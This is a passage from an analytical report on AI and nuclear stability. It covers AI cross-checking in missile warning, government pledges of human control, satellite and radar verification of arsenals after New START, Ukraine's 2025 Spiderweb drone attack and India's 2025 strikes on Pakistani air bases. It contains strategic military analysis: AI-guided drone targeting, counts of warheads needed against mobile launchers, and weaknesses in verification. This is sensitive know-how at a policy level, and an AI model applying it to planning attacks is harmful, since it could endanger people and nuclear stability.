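Cross-checking therefore seems a much better reason than speed for using AI in missile warning. At best, faster analysis adds a minute or two to the president's 14 minutes, while a good independent check can raise a 9 per cent chance of an attack to near certainty or show that the alarm is false. A state can gain far more time by not planning to launch on warning, and the Arms Control Association recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. If a state's submarines would survive an attack, its leaders can wait until they know whether any warheads have exploded. A state without such submarines would find waiting harder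 to accept.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Most governments that have taken a position on nuclear AI have promised to keep people in charge, but they have been less clear about which steps that promise covers.

The United States made its 2022 promise jointly with Britain and France. It covers actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, so on a natural reading it applies to missile warning as well as to the launch order. Shanahan notes that the promise does not mention AI. The draft of a later American declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

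American law is narrower. Under a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it would not stop a president from ordering a launch based on a mistaken AI assessment. The law does not require anyone else to agree to the order.

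According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), China also advocated human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, three years before Xi's agreement with Biden. Scharre and Depp call that agreement a valuable first step that still needs much work.

Donald Trump and Xi extended it at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it requires only human involvement, which is weaker than human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has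 explained how the understanding will work.

Boarding the Chinese ship could have started a war, even though the operation would have complied fully with the new standard in the Shenzhen understanding. A person wrote the false report, other people acted on it, and people were about to carry out the boarding.

Russia is not part of that understanding. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The nuclear dialogue it promises has no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

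An earlier summit may prove more useful in a false alarm, because a channel that works at any hour would do more to stop a mistaken launch than another statement of principle. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also planned a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with a meeting due by November.

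### Reviews and shared warning data

Governments can also look for weaknesses in their own systems through fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent checks of whether a state's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out reviews that cover AI. It argues that older reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but that these assumptions may not hold for AI.

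A good review would trace a hypothetical false alarm from the sensor to the president and identify every program that handles it. If the same model processed both the satellite and radar data, the two sources would be less independent than they looked. Reviewers would also have to trace intelligence reports from outside the nuclear system, which is much harder because the people responsible for the warning system may not know that AI helped write those reports. A state can hold such a review without trusting its rivals, which is a great advantage, but the main weakness is that a model may change soon after the review ends.

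States could also share warning data with each other. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a scientific rocket off Norway, launched to study the northern lights, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before officers concluded that it was no threat. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Software that matched each new track with a list of announced launches could prevent that mistake, and it would be much easier to test than a model for recognising attacks.

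Russian and American officers monitored shared warning data together in Colorado over New Year 2000, in case the date change caused computer errors. Later that year Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

A state planning an attack would have every reason to share false data. A rival's assurance that it has not launched anything is therefore weak evidence against a deliberate attack, though it can help explain an accident, a test or a launch by someone else. Sharing raw data could also reveal where a state's sensors lack coverage.

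Data from a third country might be more convincing. If American sensors reported a Chinese attack, Russian satellites and radars could provide a check using different equipment and software. Russia might still have a reason to lie, but an American software fault would be very unlikely to appear in Russian data too.

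## Monitoring nuclear arsenals without inspectors after New START

For more than a decade under New START, Russia and the United States told each other how many missiles, launchers and bombers they had and where they based them. They also let inspectors check a sample. The treaty has expired, and no inspector has visited since early 2020. Satellites and AI can take over much of the counting of large objects, but they are far worse at counting warheads.

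### What the inspectors counted

Twice a year, each side gave the other a full list of its forces. In between, it sent a notification whenever a launcher moved to a new base, left the factory, or gained or lost its missile. Every missile, launcher and bomber carried a unique identifier, so an inspector could check a particular one against that list.

Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At missile bases, according to Morić and Korda, the inspectors chose one missile, and the host showed them its front section, which carries the warheads, under a cover that hid their design. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the number of warheads the host had declared. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

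A photograph of a closed silo cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries. Suppose a state has 300 missiles that can each carry one to four warheads. A satellite that counts every missile shows only that the state has deployed between 300 and 1,200 warheads. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT agreements of the 1970s limited launchers instead of warheads because satellites could not count warheads and Moscow refused to admit inspectors.

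Inspections also had gaps. Only ten of the 18 could take place at active bases, and each covered the warheads on a single missile. If a state put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. If it cheated on 2 per cent, the chance would be about 18 per cent. Mobile launchers were a particular problem because Russia had an hour to lock down a base after inspectors named it, which was often long enough to drive the launchers away.

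The inspections stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. In January 2025 the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for years after the last inspection. That seems right for launchers, but the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024.

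Since New START expired in February 2026, there has been no treaty limit to verify. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. Either side can now add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles, and the other would struggle to tell.

### How analysts found China's silos

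Commercial satellites had their best-known success in the summer of 2021. On 30 June The Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, had found more than 100 missile silos under construction in China's western desert. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen announced a second silo field on 26 July, and Rod Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute announced a third on 12 August.

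As far as public accounts show, analysts found the fields by looking through images, and software did little more than store and deliver the images. The analysts knew roughly what to look for because China had already built silos at its Jilantai training area. The new sites were also easy to spot. They stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid, and inflatable domes covered many of them during construction.

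AI could probably have done the first search much faster. Suppose a program divides a million square kilometres of desert into one-kilometre squares and wrongly flags one in 10,000. An analyst would have 100 false alarms to check, which might take an afternoon. Silos, unlike mobile launchers, can't move while the analyst works.

Morić and Korda think the American government probably already knew about many of China's new silos. Their discovery in commercial images still mattered, because anyone could discuss that evidence without revealing what secret satellites can do. But the images did not show how many of the roughly 320 silos held missiles.

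### Listening for nuclear tests

One of the few published measurements of how much software can improve treaty monitoring comes from seismology. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, already has a worldwide network of sensors for detecting underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions. The network's software must determine which of the many tremors recorded at different stations came from the same event, and where that event happened.

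In 2013 the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth published results for the program NET-VISA. It estimates how often events occur in each region, how their waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them, then searches for the set of events that best explains the recordings. NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software in use at the time and found some that human analysts had overlooked.

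Nearly all of these events were earthquakes, so the 60 per cent does not measure how well the program detects nuclear tests. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, and its six tests are far too few to measure accuracy. Still, seismic monitoring has an advantage over satellite images because improving it does not help anyone find a missile launcher.

### Opening a silo for a satellite

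Morić and Korda propose replacing inspections with "cooperative technical means." In older treaties, states mostly promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, but under this proposal they would also expose their weapons when a satellite passed over. The arrangement could be informal, which would avoid the need for ratification and make it easier for China to join. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) covers planned three-way talks where governments could raise the idea.

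Russia and the United States would first recommit to New START's limits and restart their data exchanges and notifications. The inspecting state would then choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the lid for the satellite. A missile submarine in port would open its hatches in the same way.

Satellite images might not show whether an open silo is loaded. Morić and Korda could not tell whether a commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, taken at 30-centimetre resolution, showed missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites take sharper images. A secret American image that Donald Trump posted on Twitter in 2019 had a resolution of at least 10 centimetres. The host country could help by lighting the silo or painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour, though a dishonest host could put an inflatable dummy inside.

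Cloud would interfere with many of these appointments. If a camera had a clear view 30 per cent of the time, a single pass would usually fail, but five passes on days with unrelated weather would give about an 83 per cent chance of at least one clear view.

Between appointments, the inspecting state would watch for missiles being loaded. A 2000 study by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that loading a large Russian missile took about 12 hours. The job needs cranes and other vehicles that satellites can easily detect. A host that knew satellites would pass only once a day could load a missile between passes. Radar satellites passing every few hours would close that gap, even at night.

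To show how many warheads a missile carried, the host would remove the missile's outer cover during a satellite pass. The American Mk21 re-entry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead, is about 55 centimetres wide at the base. It would be between five and six pixels across in an image with 10-centimetre resolution but fewer than two at 30 centimetres, so a tight cluster would probably be hard to count in images from most commercial satellites. No satellite could distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, so the count would be an upper limit. The host would have little reason to add dummies, because each one would count against its warhead allowance.

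A simpler method would be to assume that every missile of a given type carries the same number of warheads. New START did this for bombers, counting each as one warhead whatever it carried. If every missile counts as four warheads, however, a state has no reason to load fewer.

AI would be most useful at places where nothing is supposed to change, such as warhead storage sites. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which depends on the exact distance to the ground. If nothing has disturbed the ground between two passes, the phases match closely. Tyres can break the match even where an ordinary photograph looks the same. Radar images from ICEYE showed vehicle tracks this way near a Russian base at Yelnya before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Software would compare each new pass with earlier ones and alert an analyst to unusual activity.

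The host could make such movements easier to detect by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them. It could also block the doors of storage bunkers with concrete, so that removing a warhead would take heavy equipment.

| Question | New START | Satellites alone | Satellites with the host's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many silos are there? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does this silo hold a missile? | Yes, if inspected | Only if they catch it being loaded | Probably |
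| How many warheads does this missile carry? | Yes, if inspected | No | An upper limit |
| How many mobile launchers are at this base? | Yes, unless they left first | Only those in the open | Yes, if the host displays them all |
| How many warheads are in storage? | No | No | No, but movements may show |

Remote checks disrupt a base less than a visit does, so states might accept more of them. A hundred random checks would have about an 87 per cent chance of catching a state that cheated on 2 per cent of its missiles, compared with 18 per cent for ten. These figures assume that each check would recognise a violation, but a dummy that fooled a satellite once would probably fool it every time.

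### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the information needed to check compliance with an arms limit often also helps the other side fight a war. This may help explain why states do not agree to more monitoring, despite its usefulness.

In their model, one state might build new weapons and another might monitor it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race or war. For the deal to last, the first state has to expect to lose more by cheating than it would gain. If the value of future gains and losses is not discounted, that requires

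(*λ* + *t* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *t* is the chance that monitoring detects it, *S* is the value that the deal saves, *G* is the gain from succeeding and *k* is the cost of trying. The cheater loses *S* whether it is caught or succeeds, because success soon becomes obvious.

For example, if *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the deal needs a *t* of at least about 44 per cent. If *G* is only 30, about 11 per cent is enough. A limit of 1,000 warheads can therefore work with much weaker monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter far less with the limit.

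Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, because a state that learns too much from monitoring may do better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. If that happens once *t* exceeds 60 per cent, any level of monitoring between 44 and 60 per cent will support a deal. If it happens once *t* exceeds 30 per cent, no level will. Without the security requirement, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because states could agree to more monitoring.

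The history of arms control fits this theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks were. Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos. Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on satellites. The Arms Control Association thinks this message probably helped to start the SALT negotiations in 1969.

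The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Negotiators settled on much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether each missile leaving was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

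Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, so the fit is weaker evidence than a test on every negotiation would be. In a later book, Vaynman argues that politics also matters, because changes of leadership and social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement. Better satellites may therefore be necessary for a new treaty but not sufficient.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) applies the theory to new technology. Vaynman asks how much a state can see without its rival's help, whether it can prove that it is collecting only what the two agreed, and how easily the rival can hide things. It is easier to prove what a fixed camera collects than what a human inspector collects, because both sides can check where the camera points and how sharp its images are, but nobody can prove what an inspector remembers.

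AI helps a state monitor its rivals on its own, but Vaynman thinks it will make arms control agreements less likely overall. A state cannot easily prove what its monitoring software does without revealing secrets about its other military systems. A monitored state also cannot know which harmless-looking details an algorithm might combine into something dangerous. Vaynman suggests that rivals build monitoring software together, so that both understand its limits. This seems most realistic for a small program with one task, such as counting vehicles, that both sides can test on public images.

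### Counting launchers without tracking them

Suppose a state declares 27 mobile launchers at a base, and a treaty monitor counts them in images taken once a month. A monthly count is usually enough for verification, and the positions in each image soon become useless for targeting because the launchers move.

Hourly updates on every launcher's position would barely help the monitor count launchers, but an attacker could fire just after an update. If the launchers move at 40 kilometres an hour, Li's formula for Chinese roads gives about eight warheads to target each launcher, or 216 for all 27. Half an hour after the update, the attacker would need about 80 per launcher, or 2,160 in total, which is more than the United States has deployed. The average age of the data therefore understates the risk, because the attacker chooses when to fire.

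Delaying the images is one way to allow verification while making them less useful for targeting. If the monitor received them a month late, it could still check the total, but the launchers would have moved long before. But delay does not protect anything that stays in one place, such as a tunnel entrance. A year of hourly positions, even old ones, would also reveal the crews' habits, so delayed data are much safer if they are also infrequent.

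Blurring the images works less well. Monitors and attackers both need to know that a vehicle is a launcher, so an image too blurred for targeting would often be too blurred for counting. According to a US government table that Morić and Korda reproduce, detecting a vehicle takes a resolution of about 1.5 metres, identifying its general type takes 0.6 metres and identifying it precisely takes 0.3 metres.

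It would be better for software to process a sharp image and release only the total, such as 27, without the positions, much as the factory sensor reported only whether a missile was banned. The monitor would have to trust that the host had not rigged the program, and joint development could help with that. The host would also have to trust that nobody kept the original image, a much harder problem to solve if the satellite belongs to the monitor.

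A one-time display avoids some of these problems. The host parks its launchers in the open for a scheduled pass, then sends them out again. But displaying every launcher at once would put the whole force at known places at a known time, leaving it vulnerable to attack. In 2025 Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers parked in the open, which has heightened such fears. Displaying one base at a time would be safer, but a cheating host could move its extra launchers to a base that nobody was checking that day. Leaving some launchers on patrol during each display would reduce the danger of attack, and a unique code on each launcher would help monitors recognise any that had moved between bases.

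Markings involve the same compromise. If every legal launcher always carried a visible code, a single sighting of one without a code would prove a violation. But Morić and Korda would let crews hide the markings on patrol, so an unmarked launcher on a road could be legal. Their system could check the launchers that a state chose to display, but it would be much weaker at finding undeclared ones.

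### If a rival is watching anyway

One objection is that none of these restrictions matter to a state with good satellites. If the United States can photograph a Russian base every hour, it will do so whatever a treaty says about monthly counts.

Vaynman responds that such a state already has the information, so using it to check a treaty creates no new danger. Russia would be no more exposed with the treaty than without it, and might gain a limit on American weapons. Vaynman therefore expects cheap satellites to make some agreements easier, even though they also improve spying.

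That answer is convincing if the treaty requires nothing of the state being watched. But under New START, states promised not to hide their weapons from each other's satellites, and cooperative technical means would require them to do much more. A state that paints codes on its launchers and parks them in the open gives its rival new information about them.

A host that displays its launchers may also be giving away training data. Displaying 27 launchers every month would produce 324 labelled examples a year, in different seasons and weather, and a rival could use them to train software that searches for launchers on the road. The host might respond by displaying launchers with false panels or unusual paint, so that the software learned the wrong features. Vaynman warns that it is risky to train an algorithm on data supplied by an adversary. Displaying launchers only under a standard cover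 with a code on top would give away less, but would make it easier to display a fake.

The objection is also weaker for states with few satellites of their own. China could monitor an agreement with the United States using its own satellites, but Pakistan or North Korea would depend on commercial images or help from another country.

### What satellites cannot settle

Satellites cannot count warheads inside a bunker. Morić and Korda cite estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200. Russia says it keeps these weapons in central storage, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, but nobody outside Russia can check this. Morić and Korda suggest starting with visits to sites that a state has declared empty, where inspectors would be less likely to learn anything sensitive. Satellites could then monitor these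 sites for new construction or heavy traffic, though they could miss a few warheads moved in an ordinary lorry.

Satellites also reveal little about intentions. A state might add warheads to a missile to prepare for a first strike, to respond to a rival's missile defences or to strengthen its position in the next negotiation. As with launchers leaving a garrison, AI could detect that the work was unusual but not the reason for it.

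Innocent activity could lead to a false accusation. Suppose software compares radar images of 40 storage sites once a week and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the comparisons. A state that was complying fully would still set off about 21 false alarms a year. Snowploughs or fence repairs might be the cause. SIPRI warned in a 1985 study that satellite photographs are at best useful for spotting suspicious activity, and that judging whether the activity breaks a treaty is much more subjective. In Coe and Vaynman's model, frequent false alarms make deals harder to sustain, because a state gains less from complying if its rival may punish it anyway.

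Someone could also fake the evidence using software that Vaynman describes, which creates satellite images showing buildings or roads that do not exist. Analysts can usually expose a fake by comparing it with other images, but that takes time, and the best proof may come from a secret satellite that a government does not want to discuss. Commercial images make such disputes easier to settle in public.

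A state's response to questions can be as misleading as the images. Morić and Korda write that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating than what inspectors usually find. Iraq is a serious counterexample. In the 1990s it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that hid its weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

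A new agreement would therefore need a way for states to ask questions before making accusations. New START had a joint commission for this, and Morić and Korda want a similar one. A state suspected of loading extra missiles into its silos could open the silos when a satellite next passed over. Proving that it had no warheads hidden in a tunnel would be much harder.

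## Conventional strikes on air bases in Russia and Pakistan in 2025

Bombers parked in the open are easy to count and destroy. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used small drones to destroy nuclear-capable Russian bombers. Three weeks earlier India had fired conventional missiles at Pakistani air bases, some of which may have a nuclear role. These attacks are among the few cases of conventional weapons hitting forces or sites that belong to a state's nuclear deterrent. As far as outsiders can tell, neither attacker was trying to prevent nuclear retaliation, so these were not counterforce strikes.

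### How Ukraine found and reached the bombers

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) spent 18 months preparing the attack, which it called Spiderweb. According to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, the SBU smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and hid 117 drones in wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. Lorries then carried the containers towards five air bases. The attack on Ukrainka, in the Far East, failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

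Finding the aircraft took little skill. Russia's Tu-95MS and Tu-160 bombers need a runway at least 3,000 metres long. According to Starchak's *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (2025), only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have one, and only four could house the bombers permanently. After Ukrainian drones hit the Engels base, Russia moved some bombers to Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the far north. The move put them much further from Ukraine but did not protect them from drones launched from a lorry nearby. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025), the arms control expert Pavel Podvig says that "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the aircraft were there. The attacker's *f* was therefore close to 1, as it is for silos, but the bombers lacked the concrete that protects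 silos.

Commercial satellites could also have shown where the bombers stood. The satellite company Planet photographed Olenya three days before the attack, and Janes later used the image to work out which aircraft the drones had hit. A photograph of the SBU's head shows him looking at what seem to be satellite images of the targets. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* cautions that these may have been old pictures, marked up to show where each type of aircraft is weakest. Neither Planet's image nor the photograph of the SBU's head proves that Ukraine used fresh commercial imagery to plan the attack.

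### What AI did

The SBU said that some drones lost their signal during the flight and switched to AI, which followed a planned route and set off the warhead at the target. Footage of the controls shows ArduPilot, open-source software that can fly a drone along a set route and connect it to a distant pilot over a mobile phone network. Janes thinks people probably took over near the targets, while Grey Dynamics emphasizes autonomous guidance more. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher on Ukrainian military AI, describes a mix of remote control and AI-assisted targeting, according to National Security Journal.

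The same article reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency trained AI on hundreds of pictures of old Soviet bombers in a museum at Poltava. This is plausible, but Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here's How*, attributes the story to the outlet Clash Report, not to the SBU, which ran the operation. In its statement, the SBU did not say how many drones switched to AI or whether any of them hit an aircraft, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the damage AI caused.

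Even if AI guided many of the drones, its task was far easier than searching for mobile launchers. A Tu-95MS is about 46 metres long, has four propeller engines, stands on a concrete apron and looks nothing like a lorry. The drones only had to recognise an aircraft after a short flight to a known location. AI was mainly a substitute for a radio link that Russia might jam. The attack is therefore strong evidence that cheap weapons can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft at known locations, but only weak evidence about mass detection.

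### Claimed and confirmed losses

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes used satellite images and video to count 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, a total of 22 at most. An early count in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* gave 15 destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 hit in drone footage. American officials put the number destroyed at "around 10", according to *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025).

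Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* lists the Tu-160, Russia's newest strategic bomber, among the aircraft types that the SBU said it had hit. Liang found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed one. The confirmed losses were seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and a transport aircraft. Starchak also counts at least one A-50, a rare radar aircraft, as destroyed, but Janes lists two as only possibly damaged.

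Russia had between 60 and 73 strategic bombers, which made up 12 to 13 per cent of its strategic missiles and bombers. Losing seven reduced the total by between 1 and 2 per cent. The loss did much more damage to Russia's conventional bombing capability. The Financial Times reported that the drones had destroyed or damaged about 20 per cent of Russia's operational long-range aircraft. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing the seven would take at least seven years.

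### Whether New START kept the bombers in the open

Soon after the attack, a claim spread that arms control had left the bombers exposed. According to Asianet Newsable, Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations". bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) made the same claim.

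New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) contradicts it. In Article X each side promises "not to use concealment measures that impede verification", but this promise does not apply "to the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a ban on such shelters would have disrupted normal operations.

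Podvig told Meduza that these shelters include hangars. A country had to leave a bomber in the open only when it wanted to declare the aircraft eliminated. Starchak agrees that Russia could have used hangars, provided they did not interfere with counting the bombers. In any case, Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty two years earlier.

The claim may go back to the original START treaty of 1991, which did let one side ask to see the other's bombers. According to Whiteman Air Force Base's *509th responds to START agreement request*, the United States had 12 hours to move all its available heavy bombers outside and had to leave them there until 18 hours after the request. Even under that treaty, a request could keep bombers in the open for as little as six hours.

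Starchak gives more ordinary reasons for the lack of hangars. Russian planners assumed nobody would attack the bombers, because an attack might provoke a nuclear response. Hangars also slow take-off and tie aircraft to the few bases that have them, and Russia's military bureaucracy is slow. The defence minister promised shelters in July 2024. A few days before the attack, he inspected a model of one, a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone.

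The false claim could still do harm, since a government that believes Russia lost bombers because of a treaty will be less willing to park its own weapons in the open where satellites can count them.

### India's strikes on Pakistani air bases

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism. After two nights of drone attacks by both sides, India hit at least 11 military sites, including seven air bases, on the night of 9 May, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Neither country had targeted military bases in the previous crisis, in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*.

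Nobody outside Pakistan knows for certain which bases have a nuclear role. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) think the Mirage squadrons at Masroor and Rafiqui are the most likely to have one. They are less sure about the F-16s at Sargodha and Jacobabad, though The Quint includes all four bases in its list.

| Site | Reported nuclear link | India's account | Other evidence |
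|---|---|---|---|
| Rafiqui | Mirages, probably nuclear-capable | Struck | No visible damage; Pakistan says it defended the base |
| Sargodha | F-16s, role uncertain; weapons store 10 km away | Struck | Runway damage and repairs |
| Jacobabad | F-16s, role uncertain | Struck | A large hangar hit |
| Masroor | Mirages, probably nuclear-capable | Not among the 11 sites | Repair contract after the conflict |
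| Nur Khan | Nuclear planning offices over 1 km away | Struck | Visible damage |
| Kirana Hills | Underground site with a nuclear history | Denied | Disputed videos of an explosion |

Pakistan probably keeps its nuclear bombs away from the aircraft. A former official said in 2013 that it stores each weapon in three or four parts at different places. Destroying every aircraft at these bases would therefore have left the warheads intact.

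The most serious dispute is over whether India struck Kirana Hills. According to the Stimson Center account, there was minimal evidence of a strike there, since the rumour relied on false reports of radiation leaks and on videos of unknown origin, at least one of them from another conflict. Kristensen and colleagues later took some local videos as a sign of at least one explosion, which may have been unintentional. An Indian air marshal said that his air force "is neither aware of what is there nor did it target it". A stray missile could explain both the videos and the denial, because the hills are next to the Sargodha base, which India attacked.

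India published satellite pictures of nine of the 11 sites. Commercial images confirmed damage at most of the air bases, but not at Rafiqui or the three radar sites. Jeffrey Lewis judged that the damage was not enough to disable the bases. Pakistan's military confirmed strikes on three bases, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. Pakistan's public repair contracts later listed other bases.

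It is much less clear whether AI played any part in India's strikes. The Arms Control Association warns that weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure, and states that India "launched such an attack" in 2025, but gives no evidence that the attack used AI or targeted nuclear infrastructure. The Stimson Center's detailed account does not mention AI. India did use Harop drones, but these can home in on radar signals without image recognition. India also had little need for AI to find the air bases, because they do not move.

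### What the doctrines would have allowed

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or an attack on critical sites that disrupts its ability to retaliate. Podvig argues that Spiderweb met neither condition, because retaliation depends on missiles and bombers play "at best a supporting role". Starchak adds that Russia has in practice turned the bombers into conventional weapons by using them to fire conventional missiles at Syria and Ukraine.

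Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 came closer to meeting the second condition, since Russia needs those radars to launch on warning. They did not lead to nuclear use either, though Podvig suspects Washington then hinted that Ukraine should be careful with certain targets.

Pakistan is deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons. Khalid Kidwai, who used to run its nuclear planning, said in 2024 that Pakistan has no policy against using them first. In 2002 he named the destruction of a large part of its army or air force as one possible trigger. India's strikes fell far short of that. They also did not involve a ground invasion, which Pakistan's Nasr missile, with a range of 70 kilometres, is meant to stop. Kidwai's 2015 claim that such weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations" by India now looks too strong.

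Pakistan responded with conventional missiles and drones. Early on 10 May its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons. Within about three hours, the defence minister said no meeting was planned. The announcement may have been made partly to seek outside mediation.

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan could not rely on that promise when judging an incoming missile. Pakistan believes that the BrahMos, a cruise missile India fired that night, can carry a nuclear warhead, whereas India says it is conventional. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers 300 kilometres in about six minutes. An officer tracking one towards Nur Khan could not have known what it was carrying, or whether it was aimed at the runway or the nuclear planners nearby. With better detection, the officer would have seen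 the missile sooner but still could not have identified its warhead or its target.

### Resilience, luck or limited damage

Some analysts conclude that nuclear deterrence is stronger than pessimists feared. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. It found that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation, although the two groups differed on how weak the incentives for first use were. In *Stability Under Pressure*, Akhtar (2026) also denies that deterrence collapsed, but thinks India is testing how much punishment Pakistan will absorb. The Indian admiral Arun Prakash wrote that the conflict "further expanded the space for conventional operations below the nuclear threshold", according to War on the Rocks.

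This confidence is dangerous because it encourages each side to go further next time. India struck near the boundary in Kashmir in 2016, deeper inside Pakistan in 2019 and at air bases across the country in 2025. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center account, told Dawn that South Asia has "neither crisis stability nor arms race stability".

Evidence also suggests that luck helped. According to the Stimson Center, neither side could have been sure by the last night whose turn it was to retaliate. American officials had received alarming intelligence before India's largest strikes, and their diplomacy helped to arrange the ceasefire. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that nuclear weapons did not deter the crisis and added a constant risk of misperception.

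Two cases are too few to rule out luck. If each such attack had a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be a 44 per cent chance that neither did. But the limited damage probably explains the absence of nuclear use more than either luck or resilience does. Russia lost less than 2 per cent of its strategic missiles and bombers, and there is no good evidence that Pakistan lost any nuclear weapons. Neither country had to choose between using its weapons and losing them. A campaign that destroyed half of a country's launchers, as the one in Iran may have done, would test deterrence much more severely.

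Starchak warns that similar drone attacks could hit Russian submarines in port and missile systems at known positions. Podvig doubts that Ukraine would gain anything on the battlefield from such attacks. A country that wanted to disarm its rival would have a much stronger motive.

### Promising not to attack nuclear forces

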